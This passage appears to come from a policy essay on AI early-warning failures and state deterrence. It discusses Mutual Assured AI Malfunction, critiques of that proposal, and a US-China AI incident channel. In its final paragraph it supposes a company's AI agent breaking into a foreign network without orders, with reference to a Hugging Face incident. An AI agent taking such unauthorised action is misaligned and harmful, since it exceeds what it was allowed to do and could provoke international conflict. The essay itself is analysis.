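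False alarms also make people more likely to ignore later warnings. The Soviet missile officers were right to ignore a mistaken alert order in the mid-1970s, but officials who had heard five mistaken warnings about AI might ignore a sixth that was correct. People who want to act on early warning signs can reduce this risk by tying those signs to small steps, such as more testing or a short delay, and by stating in advance what result would end the delay.

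### States watching each other's AI projects

A false alarm about AI becomes much more dangerous when the response is an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training computers and could, in an extreme case, bomb the data centres. The paper argues that the threat of such sabotage already exists and that governments should make this deterrence more stable. It proposes that states explain what they would regard as intolerable, build data centres away from cities and use inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

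Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under this proposal, a state would have to act before its rival finished, so it would need early warning of a project that the rival had strong reasons to hide. RYAN's analysts had a similar task. Watchers might look for new power stations, large orders of chips, leading researchers who stop publishing or a sudden increase in secrecy, but a company preparing an ordinary product could cause all four.

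Jason Ross Arnold makes the case about misreading most directly in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that states may fail to notice a dangerous project, or may mistake normal work for one and carry out needless sabotage. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also questioned whether threats of sabotage would produce stability. The dispute over OpenAI's loss figures supports Arnold's argument. Well-informed Americans with the company's own data could not agree whether it showed a dangerous acceleration or a company catching up, and a foreign intelligence service would normally have worse data.

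Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear red lines, that states can learn a good deal about each other's projects through espionage, and that the alternatives are worse. They have a point about red lines, since nuclear powers have lived with vague ones for decades. But a vague line is much riskier when the threatened response is supposed to come early, based on an analyst's judgement, than when it follows an unmistakable event. The threat may also encourage a state to hide its work and hurry, which would leave its rivals with less warning and a stronger reason to strike first.

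Fear of sabotage could also produce false alarms. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips and mistakes in code. A government that expected sabotage might blame a rival for a bug and retaliate.

The United States and China have taken a small step towards handling such confusion. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Neither government is obliged to use the channel, and the risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 have the same weakness. Nor can either government use the channel to prove that a secret project is harmless.

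A working channel between the United States and China could be most useful for an accident like the one at Hugging Face. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network without orders, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government, much as Soviet air defence crews took a lost airliner for a spy plane. The company might not yet know what its agent had done. Chinese officials could at least use the channel to ask before they responded, and the Americans could send them the agent's records to check.
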